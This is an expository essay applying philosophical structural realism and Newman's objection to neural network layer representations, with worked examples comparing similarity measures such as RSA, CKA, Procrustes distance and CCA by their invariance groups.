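# Which structure of a neural network's representations should a structural realist hold to be real?

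## What does it mean to be a structural realist about a network's representations?

An artificial neural network transforms its input in stages called layers. Each layer consists of units, and every input gives each unit a number, called its activation. Researchers call the list of activations that an input produces in a layer the layer's representation of that input, because they assume later layers use it for information about the input. In the philosophy of science, structural realism is the view that science gives knowledge only of the structure of the world behind the phenomena or, in a stronger form, that structure is all there is or is what is fundamental. Similarly, a structural realist about neural networks holds that the real or knowable part of a representation is a set of relations among the inputs, and that the individual activations matter only as one way of realising those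 relations.

Structural realism about a network's representations is incomplete until the realist specifies which relations are real. Within a layer, the representations of inputs lie at certain distances from one another, have similarity scores, form clusters and loops, and affect the network's output when changed. A change that destroys one kind of relation may leave another intact, so two layers can have the same structure in one sense but not in another.

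### Different activations, the same pattern

A representation matrix X records a layer's activations, with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of d units. Suppose a network classifies photographs, one of its layers has only two units, and an engineer shows it a cat, a dog and a truck. The engineer then trains a second network of the same design on the same photographs, starting from different random weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and records the same layer's activations.

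| Photograph | Network A, unit 1 | Network A, unit 2 | Network B, unit 1 | Network B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 5 | −5 | 1 |
| Truck | 5 | 2 | −2 | 5 |

The two matrices differ in every entry. But if we plot each photograph as a point in the plane, then in both networks the cat is 3 from the dog and 4 from the truck, and the dog is 5 from the truck. A quarter turn, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), maps the points of network A exactly onto those of network B.

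These numbers are invented, and real networks rarely match so neatly. But real networks do usually differ in their activations. Training runs that start from different random weights end in different matrices, even when the networks perform equally well. One reason is that the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. If we swap two units together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function, but two columns of X have changed places. Anyone who identifies a representation with its activations, column by column, must hold that the original and the swapped network represent their inputs differently, even though they behave identically on every input. A structural realist would rather say that they represent their inputs alike, and so needs a description of representations on which they do.

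### From Fresnel's equations to a layer of units

John Worrall gave structural realism its current form in 1989 to resolve a stalemate between two arguments (*Structural Realism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007). According to the no-miracles argument, the predictive success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. According to the pessimistic induction, many successful theories of the past turned out to be wrong about what the world contains, so present theories probably will too. Worrall's example was light. Augustin Fresnel derived equations for the reflection and refraction of light by treating it as a vibration in an elastic solid, the ether. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory of the electromagnetic field has no such solid, but it includes Fresnel's equations unchanged. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about the nature of light,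 but that his theory could succeed because he was right about its structure.

Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, report the complaint that equations seldom survive as intact as they do in this example. They also report Worrall's answer that old equations need only return as limiting cases of new ones, as Newton's equation of motion does in general relativity. *Structural Realism and the Interpretation of Mathematical Structure* raises a different objection, that an equation describes a physical structure only within a theoretical framework that ties its symbols to an experiment, and that the framework may change while the symbols stay the same.

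None of these philosophers had neural networks in mind, so applying their arguments to networks means extending them. In a rough extension of Worrall's argument, separately trained networks take the place of successive theories. Whatever differs between training runs corresponds to the ether, and whatever recurs corresponds to the equations. If networks with quite different activations succeed at the same task and share a pattern, that pattern is a good candidate for explaining their success. The argument is weaker here than in optics, because networks trained on the same photographs may share a pattern that merely reflects the photographs and plays no part in the computation. The difficulty about frameworks also applies to networks. Two layers could show the same distances among photographs even though one sorts them by animal and the other by background colour, if animals and backgrounds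 happen to be correlated in the sample.

Epistemic structural realism allows that the world may contain more than structure, but holds that we can know only the structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several versions of this view. In a mild version, we can know the properties and relations of things but not the things themselves. In a stricter one, we can know only their relational properties. Bertrand Russell in 1927 and Rudolf Carnap in 1928 held the strictest version, in which we can know only the logical features of relations, such as transitivity.

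The epistemic form of structural realism applies differently to a layer than to the ether, because an engineer can print out every activation of a network, while nobody could inspect the ether. The engineer still can't see which features of the activations do the representing. An epistemic structural realist about networks would have to claim that all the evidence on that question, from behaviour, comparison and experiment, determines the representation only up to some set of transformations, and that nobody can know whether any one of the transformed matrices is the true one.

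The ontic form, which James Ladyman introduced in 1998, takes structure to be basic. Some of its defenders deny that individual objects exist. Michael Esfeld and Vincent Lam accept objects but hold that they have no intrinsic properties beyond the relations in which they stand. On the ontic view, a layer's representation is the pattern of relations, and the cat's row (1, 2) gives the coordinates of a place in that pattern. Replacing (1, 2) with (−2, 1) loses nothing about the representation, provided that the other rows change accordingly. The standard objection is that relations need things to relate. This objection has less force for networks than for physics, because photographs and units exist in any case and the ontic claim concerns only what representing consists in.

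### What a group of transformations leaves unchanged

Both forms need an exact account of structure. Felix Klein proposed one for geometry in 1872, when he defined a geometry as the study of whatever a given group of transformations leaves unchanged. Rigid motions preserve lengths and angles, which Euclidean geometry studies. Stretching and shearing change lengths and angles but keep straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. Arbitrary continuous deformations can bend those lines too, and they preserve only properties such as the number of separate pieces and holes.

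A set of transformations is a group if it contains the identity (the transformation that changes nothing), an inverse for each member, and the combination of any two members. The invariance group of a measure or theory is the set of transformations of a representation that the measure or theory treats as changing nothing. Two representation matrices X and Y are equivalent under a group G if applying some transformation in G to every row of X gives Y. Equivalence behaves as sameness should, because the identity makes every matrix equivalent to itself, inverses make Y equivalent to X whenever X is equivalent to Y, and combinations make X equivalent to Z whenever X is equivalent to Y and Y to Z. The structure of X under G is whatever X has in common with all the matrices equivalent to it.

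The important groups for a layer with d units are nested. A permutation of the units is a special rotation or reflection of d-dimensional space, so permutations belong to O(d), the group of all rotations and reflections. Every member of O(d) is an invertible linear map, so it also belongs to GL(d), the group of all such maps. Invertible linear maps are in turn special cases of continuous deformations, meaning continuous one-to-one maps of the space onto itself whose inverses are also continuous.

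| Transformations that count as no change | What survives in network A |
|---|---|
| None | Every activation |
| Permutations of units | Each unit's responses, without its position: one unit gives 1, 1, 5 and the other 2, 5, 2 |
| Rotations and reflections, O(d) | Lengths, angles and the distances 3, 4 and 5 |
| Invertible linear maps, GL(d) | Linear relations between rows: 23 × cat = 8 × dog + 3 × truck |
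| Continuous deformations | Pieces and holes of the region that all possible inputs fill; of the three points alone, only that they are three |
| All one-to-one maps | That the three photographs have three distinct representations |

Further down the table, the groups get larger and preserve less structure. Any feature preserved by every transformation in a group is also preserved by every transformation in a smaller group inside it, but the reverse need not hold. For example, halving the activation of unit 1 throughout network A changes the rows to (0.5, 2), (0.5, 5) and (2.5, 2). The cat was nearer to the dog than to the truck, but it now lies 2 from the truck and 3 from the dog. A realist about distances would say that the representation has changed, apparently in a significant way. A realist about the structure that GL(2) preserves would say that it has not changed, because the equation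 between the rows still holds and a later layer that doubles its weight on unit 1 will compute what it computed before.

A larger group therefore makes more networks alike but leaves less structure for them to share. Finite samples raise a problem for the row on continuous deformations. In a space of two or more dimensions, some continuous deformation carries any finite set of distinct points to any other set of the same size, so a topological claim about a sample has to concern the region the sample was drawn from or reintroduce distances.

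### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman reviewed Russell's *The Analysis of Matter*, in which Russell had argued that perception allows us to infer the structure of the physical world but not its intrinsic character. Newman's objection depends on what a structure is. Frigg and Votsis define a structure in the usual way, as a set of objects together with a list of relations on them, where a relation is just a set of ordered pairs (or triples, and so on) of the objects. Two structures are isomorphic if a one-to-one matching of their objects maps each relation in one onto the corresponding relation in the other. This definition keeps only a relation's extension, the pairs it holds of, and drops its intension, the meaning by which we would normally pick out those pairs. In network A, "less than 3.5 apart" and "both animals" are the same relation under this definition, because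 both hold only of the cat and dog photographs.

Russell's thesis then amounts to the claim that the external world has structure W under some relation R. Newman pointed out that such a relation exists on any collection with the right number of members. *Is Structure Not Enough?* (Votsis 2003) gives a proof, which for a single relation goes as follows. Let R be a relation on a set U, and let V be any set at least as large as U. Then there is a one-to-one function r from U into V. Let R′ be the set of pairs (r(a), r(b)) for which a stands in R to b. Any set of pairs of members of V is a relation on V, so R′ exists, and r carries R onto it. The construction uses nothing about V except its size. Someone who knows only that the world has structure W therefore knows how many things there are, and nothing else beyond what logic and set theory already supply.

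The construction applies directly to a layer. Suppose the layer assigns distinct activation vectors to 1,024 inputs, and we choose any graph on 1,024 nodes, such as the friendships in a large school or a graph drawn by tossing a coin for each pair of nodes. We number the inputs and the nodes from 1 to 1,024, and say that two activation vectors stand in relation E whenever a line joins the nodes with the same numbers. E is a set of pairs of activation vectors, and with respect to E the layer has exactly the structure of the graph. There are 523,776 pairs of inputs, so there are 2^523,776 such graphs. Each of these structures exists on the activations of a trained network, on those of an untrained network, and on 1,024 distinct lists of random numbers.

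So if "these two layers share a structure" means that some relation on one is isomorphic to some relation on the other, it is true of any two layers that give the 1,024 inputs distinct representations. This is the case in the last row of the table. If every set of pairs counts as a relation, the transformations are unrestricted, and the only structure left is the number of distinct representations.

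Newman's problem remains for networks even though we know what the objects are. Russell could not say what the unperceived constituents of the world were, whereas a researcher who compares two layers knows that row 17 stands for the same photograph in both. But Newman considered a version of this reply and answered that fixing the objects still leaves the problem of choosing among the relations on them. Votsis illustrates this by adapting Newman's example. Some people in a group know each other, and someone paints a line between exactly those who do. The painted lines and the acquaintances form the same pattern over the same people, so we cannot tell from the pattern which of the two we have found. The problem is worse in a layer, because the rival relations need not even connect the same pairs of rows, and all 2 to the power of 523,776 of them exist over the same rows.

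William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman revived the objection in 1985 against a more recent formulation of structural realism. Many structural realists express the structural content of a theory by its Ramsey sentence, which replaces each term for something unobservable by "there is some property or relation such that". Frigg and Votsis state the resulting theorem, that the Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that fits the observable facts and contains the right number of unobservable things.

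Loose paraphrases of the theorem miss that a theory's Ramsey sentence carries everything the theory implies about what we can observe. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) lists among the common confusions the idea that the sentence only constrains how many things there are. The counterpart for networks would be a hypothesis of the form "this layer has some internal states, so related that the network gives such and such answers". We can test the part about the answers, but the additional claim about the interior has no content as long as "some states" may mean any states one cares to define.

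### What the replies would require of a layer

Russell replied to Newman in a letter of 24 April 1928, which archivists and scholars describe differently. BRACERS (2011), the catalogue of the Russell Archives, records that Newman's article convinced Russell that he was wrong about structure. *TLS from Petersfield*, the catalogue entry for the letter among Newman's papers at St John's College, Cambridge, says that Russell agreed with some of the criticism but defended his opinions. Landini, in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the text. Frigg and Votsis adopt the reading that Russell granted the consequences of the objection and explained that he had never been a pure structuralist in practice, since he had also assumed, for instance, that perceptions are continuous in space and time with their causes.

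A structural realist about a layer can make the same concession and name the relation without giving up much. For example, anyone with the two activation matrices can check the claim that the Euclidean distances between activation vectors put the pairs of photographs in the same order in both layers, and for most pairs of matrices the claim is false. In physics, a structural realist who names the unobservable relations seems to have become an ordinary realist, but the relations among a network's activations can be calculated, so a claim about them stops being trivial once one writes down a formula.

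We then have to ask which formula to choose, because every other computable relation also gives a checkable claim, including relations that nobody would take seriously. Frigg and Votsis report a parallel from the philosophical debate. Cruse proposed that relations we can observe in some cases, such as "larger than", should keep their meaning when we apply them to things too small to see. Ainsworth then showed that a theorem very like Newman's still applies to any relations left unnamed, so naming distance lets us learn only about distance.

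Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, traces the problem to an ambiguity. If our knowledge of a theory consists of a sentence in which "there is some" replaces every non-logical term, we know only how many objects there are. If it instead specifies a structure up to isomorphism, it is far from trivial, because we know what pattern the relations between objects form without knowing which objects they are. Lutz regards Newman's objection, on this second reading, as merely a way of expressing structural realism. To compare two layers in this second sense, a researcher must first choose relations that have the same meaning in both, then ask what pattern they form. Lutz's distinction explains why such a comparison is informative but does not settle which relations to choose.

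Votsis replies to Newman by appealing to how we arrive at a structure. We can add 133 and 123 in our heads or count two piles of objects of those sizes, and the counting is not worthless just because arithmetic gives the same total. Likewise, set theory provides every possible structure in advance, but observation leads us to one of them, and we ascribe that one to the world. Ainsworth objected that a result does not become important merely because someone reached it by observation. Discovering by experiment that eggs are eggs, for example, would be no achievement. Bueno and Meier (2019) side with Votsis in *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*, arguing that empirical structures, unlike identities, depend on how the world happens to be.

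Bueno and Meier seem right on the narrow point, and an experimenter who measures the distances in a layer has found out something contingent. But Votsis's reply still assumes that observation leads to one structure. Frigg objects that the same object can have several structures that are not isomorphic to each other, and this objection is more serious for networks than for physics. One measurement procedure extracts the distances 3, 4 and 5 from the matrix of network A, while another extracts the equation between its rows, and both results are empirical. Frigg and Votsis consider a fallback on which there is one true structure for each perspective, but they leave open whether such a weak position should be called realism.

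Another restriction comes from the no-miracles argument, which originally motivated structural realism. Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, observes that Worrall believed in relations that explain why Fresnel's theory could correctly predict a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a small disc, not merely in some relations or other that satisfy Fresnel's equations. The relations that trivialise the Ramsey sentence don't explain this success. Smithson therefore adds to the Ramsey sentence the statement that the no-miracles argument supports the structure in question. He insists that this statement must keep its ordinary meaning, because replacing it with a variable would make the Ramsey sentence trivial again.

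For a layer, the requirement would be that a relation support predictions whose success would otherwise be a coincidence. For example, a researcher might use the distances between a layer's representations of photographs to predict correctly which new photographs the network will confuse. The coin-tossed graph could not support such predictions, so Smithson's restriction rules out the absurd relations. It is less effective at narrowing down the reasonable ones. If distances and linear relations both allow good predictions, the no-miracles argument supports both, and it gives a reason to prefer one only where their predictions differ.

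Other philosophers have tried to admit only natural relations, in David Lewis's sense, or, as Melia and Saatsi suggest, to add expressions such as "it is physically necessary that" to the language of the Ramsey sentence. Smithson tests both proposals against two requirements. A reply must not bring in claims of the sort that scientific revolutions tend to overturn, and it must not rely on the interpretation of the theory that the structural realist has renounced. Judgements of naturalness do poorly on the first requirement, since being green and being hot once looked natural but turned out to be mixtures of several underlying conditions. On the second, Stathis Psillos had already objected that someone who starts with only the structure cannot tell which relations are natural.

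The second condition is much easier to satisfy for a neural network, because an engineer knows the weights and the operation each layer performs, and can alter an activation to see what follows. A restriction to causal relations would therefore not depend on a theory that might later be overthrown. Knowing the mechanism helps little, however, in deciding which relations are natural. A geometer may find distances natural and an engineer may find individual units natural, and nothing in the matrix X determines which of them is right.

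Ontic structural realists claim that Newman's objection never applied to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ladyman and Ross reject the treatment of relations as mere sets of pairs, and many in their school hold that the basic structure of the world is modal, meaning that it concerns what would happen under various conditions. Bueno and Meier add that the objection concerns what we can know, whereas the ontic form concerns what there is, although they admit that its defenders must still explain how we know it. They recommend an impure structuralism based on what Carnap called founded relations, meaning real physical relations that one can experience. An ontic structural realist about a layer would also have to explain how we know its structure. If the representation is a modal structure, one learns about it by changing the activations and observing the consequences,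 so the ontic form also leads to the restriction to causal relations.

### Where a restriction could come from

The replies to Newman all require something other than the bare pattern to determine which relations are admissible. There are four places in a network to look for it.

A network's architecture and training may help determine which transformations preserve its real structure. A typical layer applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, so permuting the units yields a network of the same design that computes the same thing, while an arbitrary rotation generally does not. A realist could hold that the true invariance group contains exactly the transformations that the architecture and training procedure leave undetermined. Individual units might then be more real than the quarter turn between networks A and B suggests.

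A second possible ground is agreement between separately trained networks, which is Worrall's own criterion in a new setting. It favours whatever structure recurs across training runs and treats the rest as accidental. It has the same weakness as the analogy with optics, because the structure may recur due to common data. It is also partly circular, because finding agreement requires first choosing how to measure it.

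Interventions supply causal grounds for holding a structure to be real. A researcher overwrites part of a layer's activations, perhaps with values from another input, and checks whether the output changes as a proposed account of the computation predicts. The coin-tossed graph fails this test if only reasonable descriptions of the activations are allowed. A theorem about causal abstraction, the formal theory of such comparisons, shows that triviality returns if any invertible function may be used to describe them.

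Finally, one can decide which structure is real by looking at the processing after the layer. A difference in the activations that doesn't affect the result of any later operation doesn't affect anything the network does. If the next layer can undo any invertible linear map by adjusting its weights, GL(d) looks like the right group. If some later step compares activations by their distance, O(d) looks like the better choice, and halving unit 1 was a real change after all. On this view, a layer's structure would depend on which later operations use it, so the same matrix could have different structures for different operations.

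## Which transformations do the distance and kernel measures ignore?

Researchers who compare trained networks have to choose which relations to measure, because they need a formula. They show the same n inputs to two networks, record a representation matrix from each, X and Y, and compute a score for how alike the matrices are. Every such measure has an invariance group, the transformations that leave its score unchanged, so anyone who uses one takes a position, often unintentionally, on which relations in a layer count as its structure. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than thirty measures and lists these transformations for each. Besides permutations, rotations, reflections and invertible linear maps, the list includes translations, which add the same vector to every row, and uniform scaling, which multiplies every activation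 by the same positive number.

To see how the main measures differ, suppose that four inputs produce the activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) in a layer with two units. These are the rows of X, and they form a square with sides of length 2. Tripling the activation of unit 2 gives Y, whose rows form a rectangle 2 wide and 6 high. The map from X to Y belongs to GL(2), but no combination of rotation, reflection, translation and uniform scaling produces it. A measure that ignores all of GL(2) therefore has to give this pair a perfect score. A measure that ignores only rotation, reflection, translation and uniform scaling can give it a lower score, and how much lower depends on the measure's formula.

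### Correlating distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two layers by the distances between their activation vectors. For each layer, the researcher computes the distance between the vectors of every pair of the n inputs, which gives a list of n(n − 1)/2 numbers, and then correlates the two lists. Units don't have to correspond across the networks, because each number in a list belongs to a pair of inputs. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) points out that RSA leaves the analyst to choose both the distance and the correlation.

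With ordinary Euclidean distance, the four inputs give six distances per layer.

| Pairs of inputs | Distance in X | Distance in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Two pairs that differ only in unit 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Two pairs that differ only in unit 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Two pairs that differ in both units | 2.83 | 6.32 |

The Pearson correlation between the columns, over all six pairs, is 0.56. The Spearman correlation, which compares the ranks of the distances, is 0.87. It is higher because the diagonals are the longest distances in both layers, so the stretch changes the ranks only by breaking the tie among the sides.

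Rotations, reflections and translations preserve every Euclidean distance, and uniform scaling multiplies all of them by one number, which changes neither correlation. Both versions of RSA therefore ignore these transformations. The Spearman version also ignores any change to the distances that preserves their order. For example, the distances in a rectangle 2 wide and 4 high have the same order as those in Y, so the two score 1.00, although no combination of rotation and scaling turns one into the other. A realist who relies on this score must hold that only the ordering of distances is real.

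Cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors, has different invariances. It doesn't change under rotations or when each input's vector is multiplied by its own positive factor, but it does change under translation, because shifting the vectors alters the angles between them. In the example, all four inputs are equally far from the origin in X, and likewise in Y, so cosine distance is a rescaled squared Euclidean distance. RSA then gives 0.59 with Pearson and 0.87 with Spearman.

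Correlation distance is one minus the Pearson correlation between two activation vectors, taken across the units. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and his colleagues used it when they introduced RSA, with Spearman correlation for the second step. "Pearson" can refer to either step, and its effect on the invariances depends on which. In the first step, it subtracts from each activation vector its mean over the units, which removes the component along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1). A rotation that moves this direction changes which component the subtraction removes, and so changes the distances. For example, the activation vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a correlation of −0.5. Rotating both by 45 degrees in the plane of the first two units changes their correlation to 0 but leaves their Euclidean distance and the angle between them the same.

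Among rotations and reflections, correlation distance therefore ignores only those that preserve or reverse the all-ones direction. These include permutations, since swapping units leaves (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged. Correlation distance also ignores a shift and a positive rescaling of each input's pattern, even if the amounts differ between inputs, so (1, 2, 3) and (12, 14, 16) count as the same pattern. Klabunde and colleagues list this version of RSA as invariant to translation, but that holds only for translations that add the same number to every unit. Correlation distance is undefined for the square because the pattern (1, 1) does not vary across the units.

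Correlation distance depends on the choice of axes through the all-ones direction, so someone who thinks the axes are arbitrary has a reason to avoid it. There is a reason to use it if one regards each unit as a meaningful axis and an input's average activation as irrelevant.

### Comparing kernels and turning one layer onto the other

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares similarities between inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for networks. In the linear version, the researcher subtracts from each column of X its mean, which removes any translation, and takes the dot product of every pair of rows. The result is an n × n kernel matrix K = XXᵀ. The same steps give L = YYᵀ for the other layer, and the score is

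CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where the sums run over all entries. This is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices if we read each as one long list of numbers. For the square, the entries of K are 2 for an input with itself, 0 for two neighbouring corners and −2 for opposite corners. For the rectangle the entries of L are 10, 8 or −8, and −10. The products sum to 160, the squares to 32 and 1,312, and the score is 160/√(32 × 1,312) = 0.78.

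If Q is a rotation or reflection, then QQᵀ is the identity, so (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The kernel matrix is unchanged, and so is the linear CKA score. Uniform scaling also leaves the score unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. Other invertible linear maps change the kernel matrix and therefore the score.

Kornblith and colleagues also tested a Gaussian kernel, exp(−distance²/2σ²), in place of the dot product. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly similarity fades as two inputs move apart. A fixed σ would break the invariance to uniform scaling, so they set σ to a fraction of the median distance within each layer. For the square and the rectangle, a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance gives 0.97, and bandwidths of 0.4 and 0.8 both give 0.77. With a narrow kernel, each input has almost no similarity to the others in the square and little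 in the rectangle, so the two kernel matrices look alike. As the bandwidth grows, the score approaches the 0.78 of linear CKA. The invariance group is the same at every bandwidth.

The Procrustes distance compares the layers directly. One centres both matrices, rotates or reflects one of them until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures what remains:

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖, over all Q in O(d),

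where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. There is no need to search for Q, because the singular values of XᵀY give the answer. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its principal directions. The squared distance is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² minus twice their sum. In the example XᵀY has the singular values 4 and 12, so the squared distance is 8 + 40 − 32 = 16 and the distance is 4. Turning the rectangle doesn't help: the best alignment leaves it where it is, with each corner 2 away from its counterpart.

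*Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) notes that this distance depends on the overall scale of the activations, whereas the corresponding angle does not. The cosine of that angle is the sum of the singular values divided by ‖X‖‖Y‖, which gives a Procrustes similarity of 16/√320 = 0.89. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) states that CKA and the Procrustes shape distance ignore the same transformations, namely translations, uniform scalings, rotations and reflections. Layers of unequal width can be compared by adding columns of zeros to the narrower one, and *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) shows that the distance then still satisfies the triangle inequality.

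### Regression and canonical correlation

Linear regression predicts each unit of one layer from all the units of the other, and scores the fit by R², the share of variance explained. Applying an invertible linear map to the predicting layer doesn't change the score, because the regression weights can undo the map. Applying one to the predicted layer can change it. For example, a predictor that records only the activation of unit 2 explains half the variance of the square but 90% of the variance of the rectangle, because most of the rectangle's variance lies along that axis. Regression is also asymmetric, since the whole square predicts unit 2 perfectly but unit 2 explains only half the square's variance. Between X and Y themselves, R² is 1.00 in both directions.

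Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) removes the asymmetry by transforming both layers. It finds one weighted sum of the units in X and one in Y that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs, then a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The usual score is the mean of these correlations, or of their squares. Because the weights can take any value, applying an invertible linear map to either layer doesn't change the score, and centring removes the effect of translations. The square and the rectangle score 1.00.

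*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) shows that CCA is equivalent to whitening both layers and then solving the Procrustes problem. Whitening a layer means transforming its activations linearly so that they are uncorrelated and have the same variance in every direction. This turns the rectangle back into a square, which is why the score is perfect. For a layer with independent columns, whitening removes exactly the features that GL(d) can change and O(d) cannot, so the choice between the two groups depends only on whether the variances of a layer's directions belong to its structure.

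| Measure | Transformations that never change the score | Square against rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean distance, Pearson | Rotations, reflections, translations, uniform scaling | 0.56 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance, Spearman | The same, and anything that keeps the distances in order | 0.87 |
| RSA, cosine distance, Pearson | Rotations, reflections, rescaling of each input separately | 0.59 |
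| RSA, correlation distance | Rotations and reflections that keep or reverse the all-ones direction; shift and rescaling of each input's pattern | Undefined |
| Linear CKA | Rotations, reflections, translations, uniform scaling | 0.78 |
| Gaussian CKA, bandwidth relative to the median | The same as linear CKA | 0.97 to 0.77 |
| Procrustes similarity | The same as linear CKA | 0.89 |
| Linear regression, R² | Invertible linear maps of the predictor; rotations, reflections and uniform scaling of the target; translations of either | 1.00 |
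| CCA | Invertible linear maps and translations | 1.00 |

### The same group, different scores

Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity have the same invariance group, and both give a perfect score only to pairs that the group relates. But the score for the square and the rectangle is 0.78 under linear CKA and 0.89 under Procrustes similarity. An invariance group determines which pairs count as identical, but not how far apart the others are.

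Both measures also use the same information, so that cannot explain the difference. The distances between inputs determine a layer's activations up to rotation, reflection and translation, so any measure that ignores those transformations depends only on the distances. For CKA, centring the squared distances recovers the kernel matrix. For Procrustes, *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) uses an equivalence with the Bures distance, which compares the two kernel matrices directly. The scores 0.56, 0.87, 0.78 and 0.89 therefore summarise the same six pairs of distances in four ways.

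The example also shows how linear CKA, Procrustes and CCA differ. The square has a spread (singular value) of 2 along each axis, and the rectangle has 2 along one and 6 along the other. Because the axes of the two figures line up, each similarity is the cosine between two lists of numbers, one for each figure. Procrustes uses the spreads, (2, 2) and (2, 6). Linear CKA uses their squares, (4, 4) and (4, 36), and CCA replaces every spread with 1. Kornblith and colleagues show that, in general, linear CKA resembles CCA with each direction weighted by the variance it explains, and they leave open whether another weighting would suit some purposes better. Linear CKA and Procrustes have the same invariance group and differ only in their similarity scores, while CCA has a different invariance group.

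The different weightings can reverse a ranking. Take the eight corners of a cube, (±1, ±1, ±1), as the activations of a layer with three units. Setting the third unit to zero flattens the cube into a square, while tripling it instead stretches the cube. The stretched cube is closer to the original by Procrustes similarity (0.87 against 0.82 for the flattened one), but the flattened cube is closer by linear CKA (0.82 against 0.70). Two structural realists could therefore agree that O(d) transformations and uniform scaling make no difference, and still disagree about which of two networks shares more structure with a third.

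This matters because trained networks almost never match exactly. A realist who follows Worrall would want to claim that structure survives approximately from one training run to the next, and a group alone doesn't define "approximately". *Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers some reassurance by proving that a high linear CKA implies a high similarity after Procrustes alignment with scaling, so the two measures can diverge widely only when CKA is not high. It also stresses that raw CKA and RSA are sensitive to duplicated units. The rectangle shows why, since a layer with one copy of unit 1 and nine identical copies of unit 2 has exactly the same distances as Y. Neither the distances nor the group determines whether nine copies of a unit amount to more structure than one.

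The measures also depend on which inputs we compare. Khaous and Wisniewski argue that no invariance covers this choice, because we make it before computing the distance matrix. If we drop the corner (−1, −1) from both layers, linear CKA rises from 0.78 to 0.85, although the map between the layers is unchanged.

Distances in a layer can be measured in a straight line or along a curved surface. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, consider inputs that vary continuously and so trace out such a surface. If one layer lays the surface flat and another rolls it up, straight-line distances between inputs differ greatly, and the layers are dissimilar by Procrustes and CKA. Distances along the surface are the same in both. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino's measure compares how much each network stretches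 small steps in every direction at each point. It ignores rolling as well as rotations, so it keeps less of the layer's arrangement in space, but it penalizes stretching more heavily. If the four inputs are the corners of a continuous square that the stretch affects evenly, the measure's similarity score for X and Y is 0.33.

### The argument against ignoring every invertible linear map

The case for ignoring every invertible linear map, the group GL(d), is that the next layer can undo any such map A by adjusting its weights. If X becomes XA and the weight matrix W becomes A⁻¹W, their product is still XW. Kornblith and colleagues grant that this makes the invariance intuitive, but they argue against it with a theorem.

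Let X and Y be n × d matrices of rank n, with one row per input and one column per unit, which requires d ≥ n. Any measure that is invariant to invertible linear maps gives X and Y the same score against every third representation, because some invertible matrix A satisfies XA = Y. The n rows of X are linearly independent, so we can add d − n rows to form an invertible d × d matrix X′, and we can extend Y to Y′ in the same way. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and X′A = Y′, and the first n rows of this equation give XA = Y.

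CCA also ignores translations, so the problem arises with one unit fewer. The cat, the dog and the truck from the opening example form a triangle in a layer with two units, and a linear map plus a translation can turn any triangle into any other. CCA therefore gives 1.00 to every pair of two-unit layers in which the three photographs do not lie on a line, even if one of the layers puts the truck almost on top of the cat. With four inputs in two units, CCA distinguishes a parallelogram from other figures.

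This is a milder version of Newman's result, in which unrestricted relations leave only the number of inputs. Here, GL(d) on a wide layer leaves only the fact that the inputs' representations are linearly independent. Kornblith and colleagues point out that this case arises in practice, since some convolutional networks (networks that apply the same small filters across an image) have more units in a layer than there are examples in the training set.

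One can reply that the theorem concerns the sample, whereas the relations that GL(d) preserves hold over all possible inputs and can be detected only if the number of inputs, n, is large enough. The effect shrinks as n grows, which supports this reply. For two layers of independent random activations, the mean squared canonical correlation is on average d/(n − 1), so unrelated layers of 512 units score 1.00 on 513 inputs, 0.50 on 1,025 and 0.01 on 51,201. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in trained convolutional networks, where measures with looser equivalences needed more inputs to settle on a stable value. They also suggest treating each image position in a convolutional layer as a separate row and each filter as a column, which gives far more rows than columns.

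Small samples are a problem for linear CKA too. For two unrelated random layers it is about d/(d + n), so with 512 units it would still be about 0.33 on 1,025 inputs, and close to 1 on a handful. Klabunde and colleagues report a recent recommendation to use a debiased estimator for this reason, especially when there are fewer inputs than units. But unlike a GL(d)-invariant measure, CKA isn't constant across full-rank representations in wide layers, so it can still distinguish two that cluster the inputs differently.

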